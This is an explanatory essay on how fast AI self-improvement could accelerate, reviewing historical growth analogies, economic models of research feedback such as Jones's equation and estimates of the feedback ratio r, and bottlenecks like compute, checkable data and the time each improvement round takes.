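Human evolution is the only known case of a jump in intelligence itself. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection must have produced the human brain by adding fairly few genes to an ape. That brain was selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, but it could also design nuclear plants. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities at once, and that AI researchers could come across such a change too.

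Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technology. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on science or on passing knowledge to later generations, so easy improvements in those skills could go unused for millions of years. Once selection began to favour those skills, progress was fast because the easy improvements were still available. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. Its sales soar when it opens one, but only because the boss had neglected something obvious. Christiano expects AI companies to work on usefulness all along and to make the easy improvements early.

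*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this reply into two claims and doubts both. It gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30 per cent chance that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement. Culture may have a steep threshold. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average, and at 95 per cent it lasts for about twenty. A small gain in copying would then have brought a large gain in accumulated knowledge even if evolution had been selecting for culture from the start. Developers also overlook improvements, as when the field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*.

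Christiano's reply, like his argument about incentives, is more persuasive for abilities that companies deliberately improve, which now include skill at AI research, than for abilities that arise as by-products of training. The AI Impacts data fit this division. Trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when people put more effort into them. In any case, the human jump was not an example of self-improvement by Yudkowsky's own account.

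### A million years of growth

The long-run growth of the human population is a closer precedent, because it involved a feedback loop. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. For most of history, better technology allowed more people to survive, and they produced more inventions. In the simplest version of the model, the population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, which leads to a vertical asymptote.

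| Year | World population (millions) | Annual growth rate until Kremer's next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.6% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

The fit is loose, since the population grew 34-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1 while its growth rate less than doubled. But Kremer also found that among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people went on to have faster technological change.

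If Kremer is right, a self-reinforcing process sped up for hundreds of thousands of years without any event that marked its start. It also stopped accelerating long before growth became infinite. World output followed a similar course. According to Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth*, output took a thousand years to double after AD 1. Later doublings took about 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, and eventually the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20. Kremer argues that population growth slowed because people with high incomes have fewer children, so better technology no longer produces many more inventors. That limit would not apply to AI, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its models.

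*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the same history of world output into three periods of steady growth, or "modes". The economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and Hanson's preferred model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years once it fully takes over. The average error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best single accelerating curve, which had output becoming infinite in 2004. The three-mode fit is more accurate partly because it has more adjustable parameters.

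In Hanson's model, farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry arrived much more gradually because it also made farms more productive. Yet even farming populations seem to have grown for several thousand years before farming dominated the world economy, around 5000 BC. During that time, an observer who knew only the world total would have missed farming's faster growth. Faster AI research inside a few companies could go unnoticed in the same way.

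Hanson also estimated how fast a fourth mode might grow. If it differs from industry by as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors, output would double every one to three weeks. His other model, which fits the past almost as well, gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. The abstract of a later version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. With so few past transitions, the range matters more than any single figure. The data are also poor. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built another statistical model of this history doubted that people learned more from the mathematics than from "hand-wavy verbal debate".

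### How far the analogies reach

The Astral Codex Ten essay calls trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". One side says AI is an economic change like the Industrial Revolution and will be slow, the other says it is an invention like the atomic bomb and will be fast, and neither has a rule for choosing between the two comparisons. AI Impacts' count is better than a hand-picked example, but it has the same problem, because nobody knows whether AI research resembles the jumpy trends or the smooth ones. The count therefore supports a starting guess that large jumps are uncommon, but it doesn't give a probability for AI that anyone should rely on.

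An analogy is more useful for showing that something can happen than for predicting it. The Chicago reactor showed that gradual inputs can have sudden effects, and Kremer's population figures are equally good evidence that a feedback loop can begin slowly. Neither case shows how strong the feedback loop in AI research is, or when it might become self-sustaining.

The cases suggest looking for warning in measurements of how close a process is to its threshold. The range of aeroplanes and the activity of a piece of foil in the Chicago pile both tracked this, whereas records of Atlantic crossings and the pile's power output would have given no warning. For AI research, the corresponding measurement would be how much each generation's gain adds to the next.

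## Growth models: when AI research becomes self-sustaining

Long before AI could do research, economists were asking how much one discovery contributes to the next. In 1995 Charles Jones published an equation that relates the pace of discovery to the number of researchers and to what they already know. Most of the recent models of AI self-improvement adapt this equation.

### The standard equation

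In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ describes how well research divides among many people. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β describes "fishing out", the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

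Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. With β at 0.4, for example, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. Such a field has to keep adding researchers to hold its growth steady, and Cunningham and colleagues report this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

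Full automation changes the result, because the amount of labour then depends on A. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So AI labour equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, the growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). Each gain in efficiency still makes the next one harder to find, but it also supplies more researchers to look for it. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the feedback ratio r = λ/β is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead uses r for 1+λ−β, which is also above 1 when λ is larger than β.

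The equation also shows how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ−β is 0.2, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. If it is −0.2, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes a year in both cases.

| Doubling | Months if λ−β = 0.2 | Months if λ−β = −0.2 |
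|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 41.8 |
| First ten together | 70 | 242 |

A thousandfold gain takes just under six years in one case and about twenty in the other. The ratio r determines only which of these two patterns to expect. The pace depends on the difference between λ and β, so two fields with the same r can accelerate at very different rates.

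*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this is a model of an explosion in labour, because the AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but no cleverer. Since a company could also use its AI researchers to make smarter systems, the essay treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### Crossing the threshold while people still do research

The same reasoning applies to the years when people and AI share the work. The illustration below assumes that AI labour can replace human labour on any research task, that the company's staff and chips stay fixed, and that λ and β don't change.

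Let s be the share of research labour that AI does. A one per cent gain in efficiency produces one per cent more AI labour, so if AI does half of the research, total labour rises by half a per cent. The extra labour raises the growth rate by λ · s per cent, while the extra difficulty lowers it by β per cent. Growth therefore begins to speed up when s passes β/λ, which is 1/r. This threshold is 80 per cent if r is 1.25 and 50 per cent if r is 2. If r is 1 or less, growth never speeds up, even when AI does all of the research.

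The next table uses λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, so r = 1.25. It compares AI's efficiency and its growth rate with their values at the crossing.

| Share of research labour done by AI | Efficiency (crossing = 1) | Growth rate (crossing = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 198 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 110 |
| 80% | 1 | 100 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 102 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 107 |
| 99% | 25 | 124 |

Growth slows until the crossing, so progress is slowest just as it becomes self-sustaining. Growth then speeds up gradually. If efficiency were tripling every year at the crossing, growth would be only 2 per cent faster nine months later, and would take more than two and a half years to become 25 per cent faster. In practice, companies keep hiring people and buying chips, which could hide the low point completely.

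The assumption that AI can replace people on any task is strong. If some jobs still need a person, AI could do 90 per cent of the hours but contribute much less than 90 per cent to the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better measure for such cases. When a company divides its research budget efficiently, the fraction it spends on an input equals the percentage rise in research effort from a one per cent increase in that input. The practical counterpart of s is therefore the share of research spending that goes on running AI. They found no public data on this share.

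### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, produced an early, detailed model of partial automation in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). It has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, according to a review on Astral Codex Ten. Davidson ranked AI systems by the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

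Davidson guessed that the more capable system would need between ten and a billion times as much adjusted computing power, most likely around ten thousand times. In his model, AI helps close this gap by attracting investment and taking over research on software and chips. Closing it takes about three years. He expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in another one to twelve months.

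This last stage is so short because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Astral Codex Ten quotes a sample calculation in which 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the quality of AI software, or 40,000 years of work. By the time AI matches people, a doubling might need a hundred times as much, or 4 million years of work. But a company with enough chips to train such a system could use a tenth of them to run 100 million copies. If each copy did as much per day as a person, they could finish the doubling within about a month.

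Davidson's dates now look too late. His median for human-level AI was 2043, and he expected investors to recognize AI's potential around 2034, which the reviewer already considered much too distant. Changing most of the model's parameters moved the dates but didn't remove the acceleration. The acceleration did disappear if adding researchers brought almost no benefit, if the tasks AI couldn't do held up all the others, or under the model's own "conservative" settings.

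### Estimating r from past research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined what would happen if AI took over all AI research and the supply of chips then stopped growing. They imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, those doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, and all the later doublings happen within the first eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an r of 1.

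Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because r is the number of times software's efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson use an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch measured how fast the computing power needed for training had fallen, and used the number of people publishing in the field as a stand-in for research effort. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson compare this with estimates for other kinds of software.

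| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the crudest, because Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement in algorithms of 28 per cent a year by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 per cent a year. The chess programs and logic solvers are also poor guides to modern AI, since they don't use deep learning, the training of large neural networks that today's leading systems depend on. Image recognition is therefore the best evidence, and its range includes values above and below 1.

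Eth and Davidson nevertheless put r at roughly 1 to 4. They argue that the image-recognition figure omits both improvements made after the main training run and gains in AI's capabilities, and that each omission might justify doubling it. On the other hand, the historical method attributes all of the progress to researchers, although their supply of chips was growing too.

Progress could still be fast if r were below 1. If r is 0.7 and full automation has cut the first doubling to one month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings together improve software about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both examples exaggerate the difference between a high and a low r because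 they set λ to 1, which assumes that researchers never get in one another's way.

### How large an explosion?

Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated r more carefully in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They started from the same image-recognition figure and adjusted it five times.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
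| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns to research worsen before full automation | 1.2 |

Several of these steps rest on very little evidence. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 and leaving the other steps unchanged gives a final r of about 1.0, which is at the threshold. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that progress will accelerate after full automation.

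Their model also needs a starting speed. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but it would speed up research by less than that, because many researchers get in one another's way and experiments still need chips. Surveys of AI researchers and simple calculations mostly suggested that software progress would become between 5 and 28 times faster. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

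Finally, they assume that software has a ceiling, between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated system. The ceiling is largely guesswork, based on comparisons with how efficiently people learn. As software approaches it, r falls towards zero.

They ran the model many times with different values for these inputs. In 57 per cent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in 18 per cent, at least ten years of progress did. They also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the broad result was the same. That version partly addresses their own objection that earlier systems might already have found the easiest improvements.

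With every input at its median, most of the speed in this model comes from the initial boost rather than from the feedback. Software progress starts at eight times its previous pace. Over the next seven or eight doublings, the pace rises by only about a sixth, and then it begins to fall. On these figures, whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference to the first few months. The value of r matters much more when it is well above 1 and the ceiling is far away, and the model's most extreme results come from that combination.

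### Is the feedback already strong enough?

These estimates are for a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calibration for the present and found that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and research is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so the return is about 1. The response of ability to efficiency comes from Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to that score, and the economists assume that doubling efficiency does the same. In the units of their formula, this response is 6.5.

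The remaining quantity is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. Nobody has measured it directly, so the economists calculated how large it would have to be for AI research to become self-sustaining. With the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so in this model, the upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

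The economists estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold. The economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, in which case the true gain per point is even further below the threshold.

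This conclusion is sensitive to the other numbers. The paper also lists an estimate by Anson Ho, published by Epoch, that efficiency grows tenfold a year once every stage of development is included. With that figure and no other change, the required gain falls from 15 per cent to about 7, and the feedback would already be self-sustaining. The required gain could also be larger, because research effort may have been growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean a lower return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

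The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest point may have been worth more than the first. In their note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. We can reasonably conclude that the feedback could be within about a factor of two of the threshold, but we cannot say with any confidence which side it is on.

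Better measurements would help, though they would describe only the present. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that returns over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because what happens later depends on how those returns change. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of how returns might get worse. Suppose training has two necessary stages, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other stage.

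Another kind of feedback could also help progress sustain itself. A better model earns more money, which buys chips and data for building a still better one. In the calculation based on 9 per cent, the research feedback alone has a strength of about 0.6, short of the threshold of 1. Feedback through money would close the gap if it supplied the other 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues say that such effects already operate inside individual companies, but that calculating their strength would require estimates of five more quantities. They expect the effects that run through the wider economy to be slower.

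### When companies improve one another's AI

Companies also learn from their rivals by reading their papers, hiring their staff and using their models. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models these exchanges with a "reproduction number", much like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It equals χ · a / σ, where a is the amount by which better AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

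As with Yudkowsky's *k*, improvements grow from one round to the next if Burtsev's number is above 1 and fade if it is below. This is the same threshold as in the standard model. In the earlier illustration, where people and AI are substitutes, the number equals r multiplied by AI's share of research labour. With r at 1.25, it reaches 1 when AI does 80 per cent of the work.

In the basic version of Burtsev's model, a larger budget makes research faster without changing the reproduction number, so the speed of progress is weak evidence of whether AI research sustains itself. Crossing the threshold may also matter less than it sounds. In a simulation without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach broad human-level ability and another 72 years to go far beyond it. Weak feedback that never reaches the threshold shortens the second period to 53 years. In another simulation, the reproduction number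 peaks at about 1.06 and drops back below 1 before AI reaches human level, and the second period lasts 12 years. Burtsev chose the settings to show different kinds of behaviour, so these durations are not forecasts, but the results suggest that a reproduction number close to 1 deserves attention whether it is above or below 1.

Exchange between companies can push an industry over the threshold even if each company alone is below it. Suppose that at each of two companies, an improvement worth 1 leads to a further improvement worth 0.7 in the next round. Without exchange, each company's gains would fade. But if an improvement worth 1 also leads to one worth 0.4 at the other company, it produces improvements worth 1.1 across the two in the next round and 1.21 in the round after that, so their combined gains grow.

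Burtsev compares three imaginary industries. In the first, secretive laboratories share little and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. AI takes about six years to go from human-level ability to far beyond it. In the second, every laboratory is below the threshold, but they learn a great deal from one another, and the same transition takes less than three years even with 20 per cent less research effort. The third, made up of competing national blocs that put in more effort but share less, reaches human-level AI soonest, and the transition then takes more than four years.

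Nobody has measured how much real AI companies improve one another's research, so we don't know which of these industries the real one resembles. But the industry as a whole could have crossed the threshold even if no single company has, and an auditor who checked the companies one at a time could miss this.

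## What could keep self-improvement slow

A feedback loop that is strong in theory can still be limited by something AI cannot supply. Sceptics usually point to work that only people can do, chips for experiments, training data, or the time needed to build and test each new system.

### Work that AI cannot take over

If AI does half the work in every research project instantly and leaves the rest to people, research goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. More generally, if AI does a share p of the work k times as fast as people, the whole project goes 1/(1 − p + p/k) times as fast. Computer architects call this Amdahl's law, and Lambert applies it to AI research.

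| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Faster AI hardly helps while people still do half of the work, but it matters a great deal once they do only 1 per cent of it.

The same arithmetic can produce a long, gradual speedup and then a late surge. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the original work each year and does that work instantly. Research would be twice as fast after five years. Someone who assumed it would keep doubling every five years would expect it to be about three and a half times as fast by the ninth year, but it would be ten times as fast, and a year later no human work would be left to slow it down. The surge disappears if the last tasks are much harder to automate than the early ones. If the human share of the work halves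 every year, the pace of research doubles every year. If each halving takes longer than the one before, the gradual speedup can last for decades.

Economists call the tasks that slow down all the others "weak links". They help explain why economies still grew by a few per cent a year while computing became many millions of times cheaper. Citing Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies most of the growth models, Cunningham and colleagues say that if a company adds AI labour to its research much faster than human labour, each further addition of AI labour is worth less. Some tasks also have little room for improvement. If the low-level programs that run on a company's chips already use half of the chips' capacity, no amount of AI research can make them more than twice as efficient.

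People disagree about which part of AI research will be the bottleneck. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), Lambert expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but not forming hypotheses and intuitions. He adds that much of science is communicating with colleagues. If experiments take up half of a researcher's time, research as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast by his forecast. He also discusses a podcast on which two AI researchers, John Schulman and Charlie O'Neill, estimated when AI would make people in their field ten times as productive. Schulman said about two years, while O'Neill said five to ten because researchers would still have to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next.

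The human share need not stay fixed, however. A company held up by a few experts might run ten experiments at once instead of asking someone to pick the best one, or accept a machine's slightly worse choice. Even a permanent bottleneck would allow a great deal of progress first. Suppose efficiency had been tripling every year, and AI then makes research ten times as fast but never helps any further. If staff and chips stay the same, the standard equation with β at 0.4 implies that growth takes about two years to fall back to its old rate as ideas get harder to find. By then efficiency has risen about 300-fold, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

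### Chips for experiments

Researchers can't know whether a new training method is better until they train a model with it. If AI supplied a million new researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers would be waiting to run experiments. They could meanwhile think harder about which experiments were worth running. How much limited compute would slow progress depends on how far such thinking can replace experiments.

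Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which a company raises the computing power it uses per worker when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. Labour and computing power are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The next table applies the formula from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), with equal weight on both inputs and a fixed supply of chips. The entries show total research effort, which starts at 1.

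| Research labour (start = 1) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers there are. With an elasticity above 1, there is no such limit, and an explosion requires only a feedback ratio r above 1. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as the field advances. If they did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

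The estimate of the elasticity is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. The 27 yearly observations combine staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the rental price of the chips each company probably used. The method tests whether companies bought much more computing power per employee as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

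The answer depends on what researchers need chips for. If any computing power is useful, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models. The cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, because models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments. If researchers need experiments of this size, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

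Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments each company could run never changes in their calculation. That number is the most important input to the −0.10 estimate, which they warn could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10 per cent. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about how OpenAI divides its computing power.

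AI might also learn more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from tests at a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, in effect assuming that AI will be no better at such predictions than people are. If AI gets better at them, the same chips will support a growing amount of useful research, even if experiments remain essential.

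Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure the bottleneck directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

The supply of chips is not fixed either. It has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate in the same paper, though shortages of power and capital could slow it. *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that AI could design better chips and help produce more of them, so progress could accelerate even if improvements in software alone stalled. This acceleration would start more gradually, but it could become very fast and might raise effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. A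 compute bottleneck may therefore delay an explosion without preventing it. The delay would be valuable because a new chip factory takes years to build and is hard to hide.

### Data and answers nobody can check

Much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works well for mathematics and code, but much less well for a business strategy or a research agenda, because no program can check the result and the outcome may take years to appear. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that performance on such tasks may plateau. He is not sure that even unlimited computing power would let current methods master them.

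Lambert's example is AI writing, whose quality has more or less levelled off where human tastes begin to conflict. He also largely agreed with the researchers on the podcast that current methods solve problems people know how to state, but do not carry over well to harder problems in fields where people can only partly check the answers. He regards progress in mathematics as an exception. Within AI research, Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new model architectures.

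Companies are spending heavily to make more kinds of work checkable. invertedpassion describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that builds practice environments for AI. To teach a model to handle a cross-border buyout, for example, a firm hires an expert in such deals to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments to train their models. AI agents can now speed up parts of the process, including the interview with the expert, so AI is beginning to help relieve the data shortage that limits its own improvement. An expert still has to define success, which is hardest for the work that most needs good judgement.

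A shortage of ordinary training data may matter less. Cunningham and colleagues cite research arguing that most improvements in algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would ease the shortage.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from AI's success on checkable problems. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that this success helped change his mind about how soon AI would match the best human AI researchers. He now thinks this is at most a couple of years away and possibly only months. His view is more convincing for some parts of the research than others. A program can measure whether a new method lowers a model's prediction errors or shortens its training, but it cannot determine which abilities the next model should have.

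Both sides could be right about different abilities. The lack of checkable answers could delay AI that can run a company or a hospital much more than it slows self-improvement.

### The time each round takes

An AI improvement helps researchers find the next one only after a full generation time, and Burtsev counts the time needed to validate the successor as part of this delay. The standard growth equation leaves out the delay because it treats progress as continuous, with every tiny improvement helping immediately. Ord compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl grows in steps. Those steps are too short to notice, but one round of AI improvement can take months or years.

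These steps make it much harder for growth to reach a vertical asymptote. If each round takes six months, only ten can finish in five years. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so ability is still finite at the end. An AI whose gain in each round equals the square of its present ability would improve very fast but never reach an asymptote, although it would reach one in the continuous version of the same equation.

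An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds within a finite time, which is possible only if the rounds keep shortening quickly enough. The table compares three cases in which the first round takes a year.

| Length of successive rounds (months) | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 100 rounds | Time for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
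| 12, 6, 4, 3 … | 2.9 years | 5.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | just under 2 years | just under 2 years | just under 2 years |

In the middle row, the rounds shrink toward zero length, but their total length still grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds can't finish by any date. In the bottom row, all the rounds fit into two years. Ord calls the requirement that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher who described a runner completing infinitely many ever-shorter stages. Unless the rounds meet this condition, ability can't reach an asymptote, however much it improves per round. If they do meet it, a rise of one unit per round is enough, provided ability has no ceiling.

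Ord illustrates the idea with computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of doubling them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speeds become infinite after four years. The model's weak point is that chip factories don't work faster just because the people planning them think faster.

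Some rounds are already very short. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same, and he expects each of the longer ones to have some minimum length. He thinks an explosion would then plausibly go through four phases:

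1. Ability grows exponentially at the pace set by human researchers.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and ability grows exponentially at a much higher, steady rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A minimum length for each round rules out an asymptote, but progress could still be fast. If each round improves ability by half, two rounds a year give a 2.25-fold gain. With a minimum of one month per round, the annual gain could reach about 130-fold. The question for safety is how short the rounds can get, and Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report these generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

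The pace of progress at one moment is not enough to determine which kind of growth is under way. Suppose AI's ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, ability grows about 300-fold in a year but never reaches a vertical asymptote, although an economist used to the standard equation might conclude from the first three months that it is heading for one. Because of examples like this, Ord holds that measurements over a limited period cannot identify the kind of growth without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Measurements of AI's ability are also rough, and close to the dividing line small differences have huge effects on the outcome.

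He does not dismiss such measurements. A loop that currently sustains itself would be some evidence for an explosion, and better evidence if it is getting stronger. His result is also less discouraging for safety than it sounds, because a government preparing for the next two years doesn't need to know whether growth will ever become infinite. It can learn something about those two years from current trends, especially the length of the rounds.

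### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert thinks several ordinary obstacles together will prevent a fast takeoff. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to its own development but friction uses up much of the gain. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

Part of the friction comes from running many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot by using three or four, and some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. AI managers could hand out the tasks instead, though Lambert expects them to run into the same problem before long. Copies of similar models tend to suggest similar ideas, so the ten-thousandth agent will often repeat what another has tried. In the standard equation, this would appear as a low λ. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many agents make research only about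 three times as fast.

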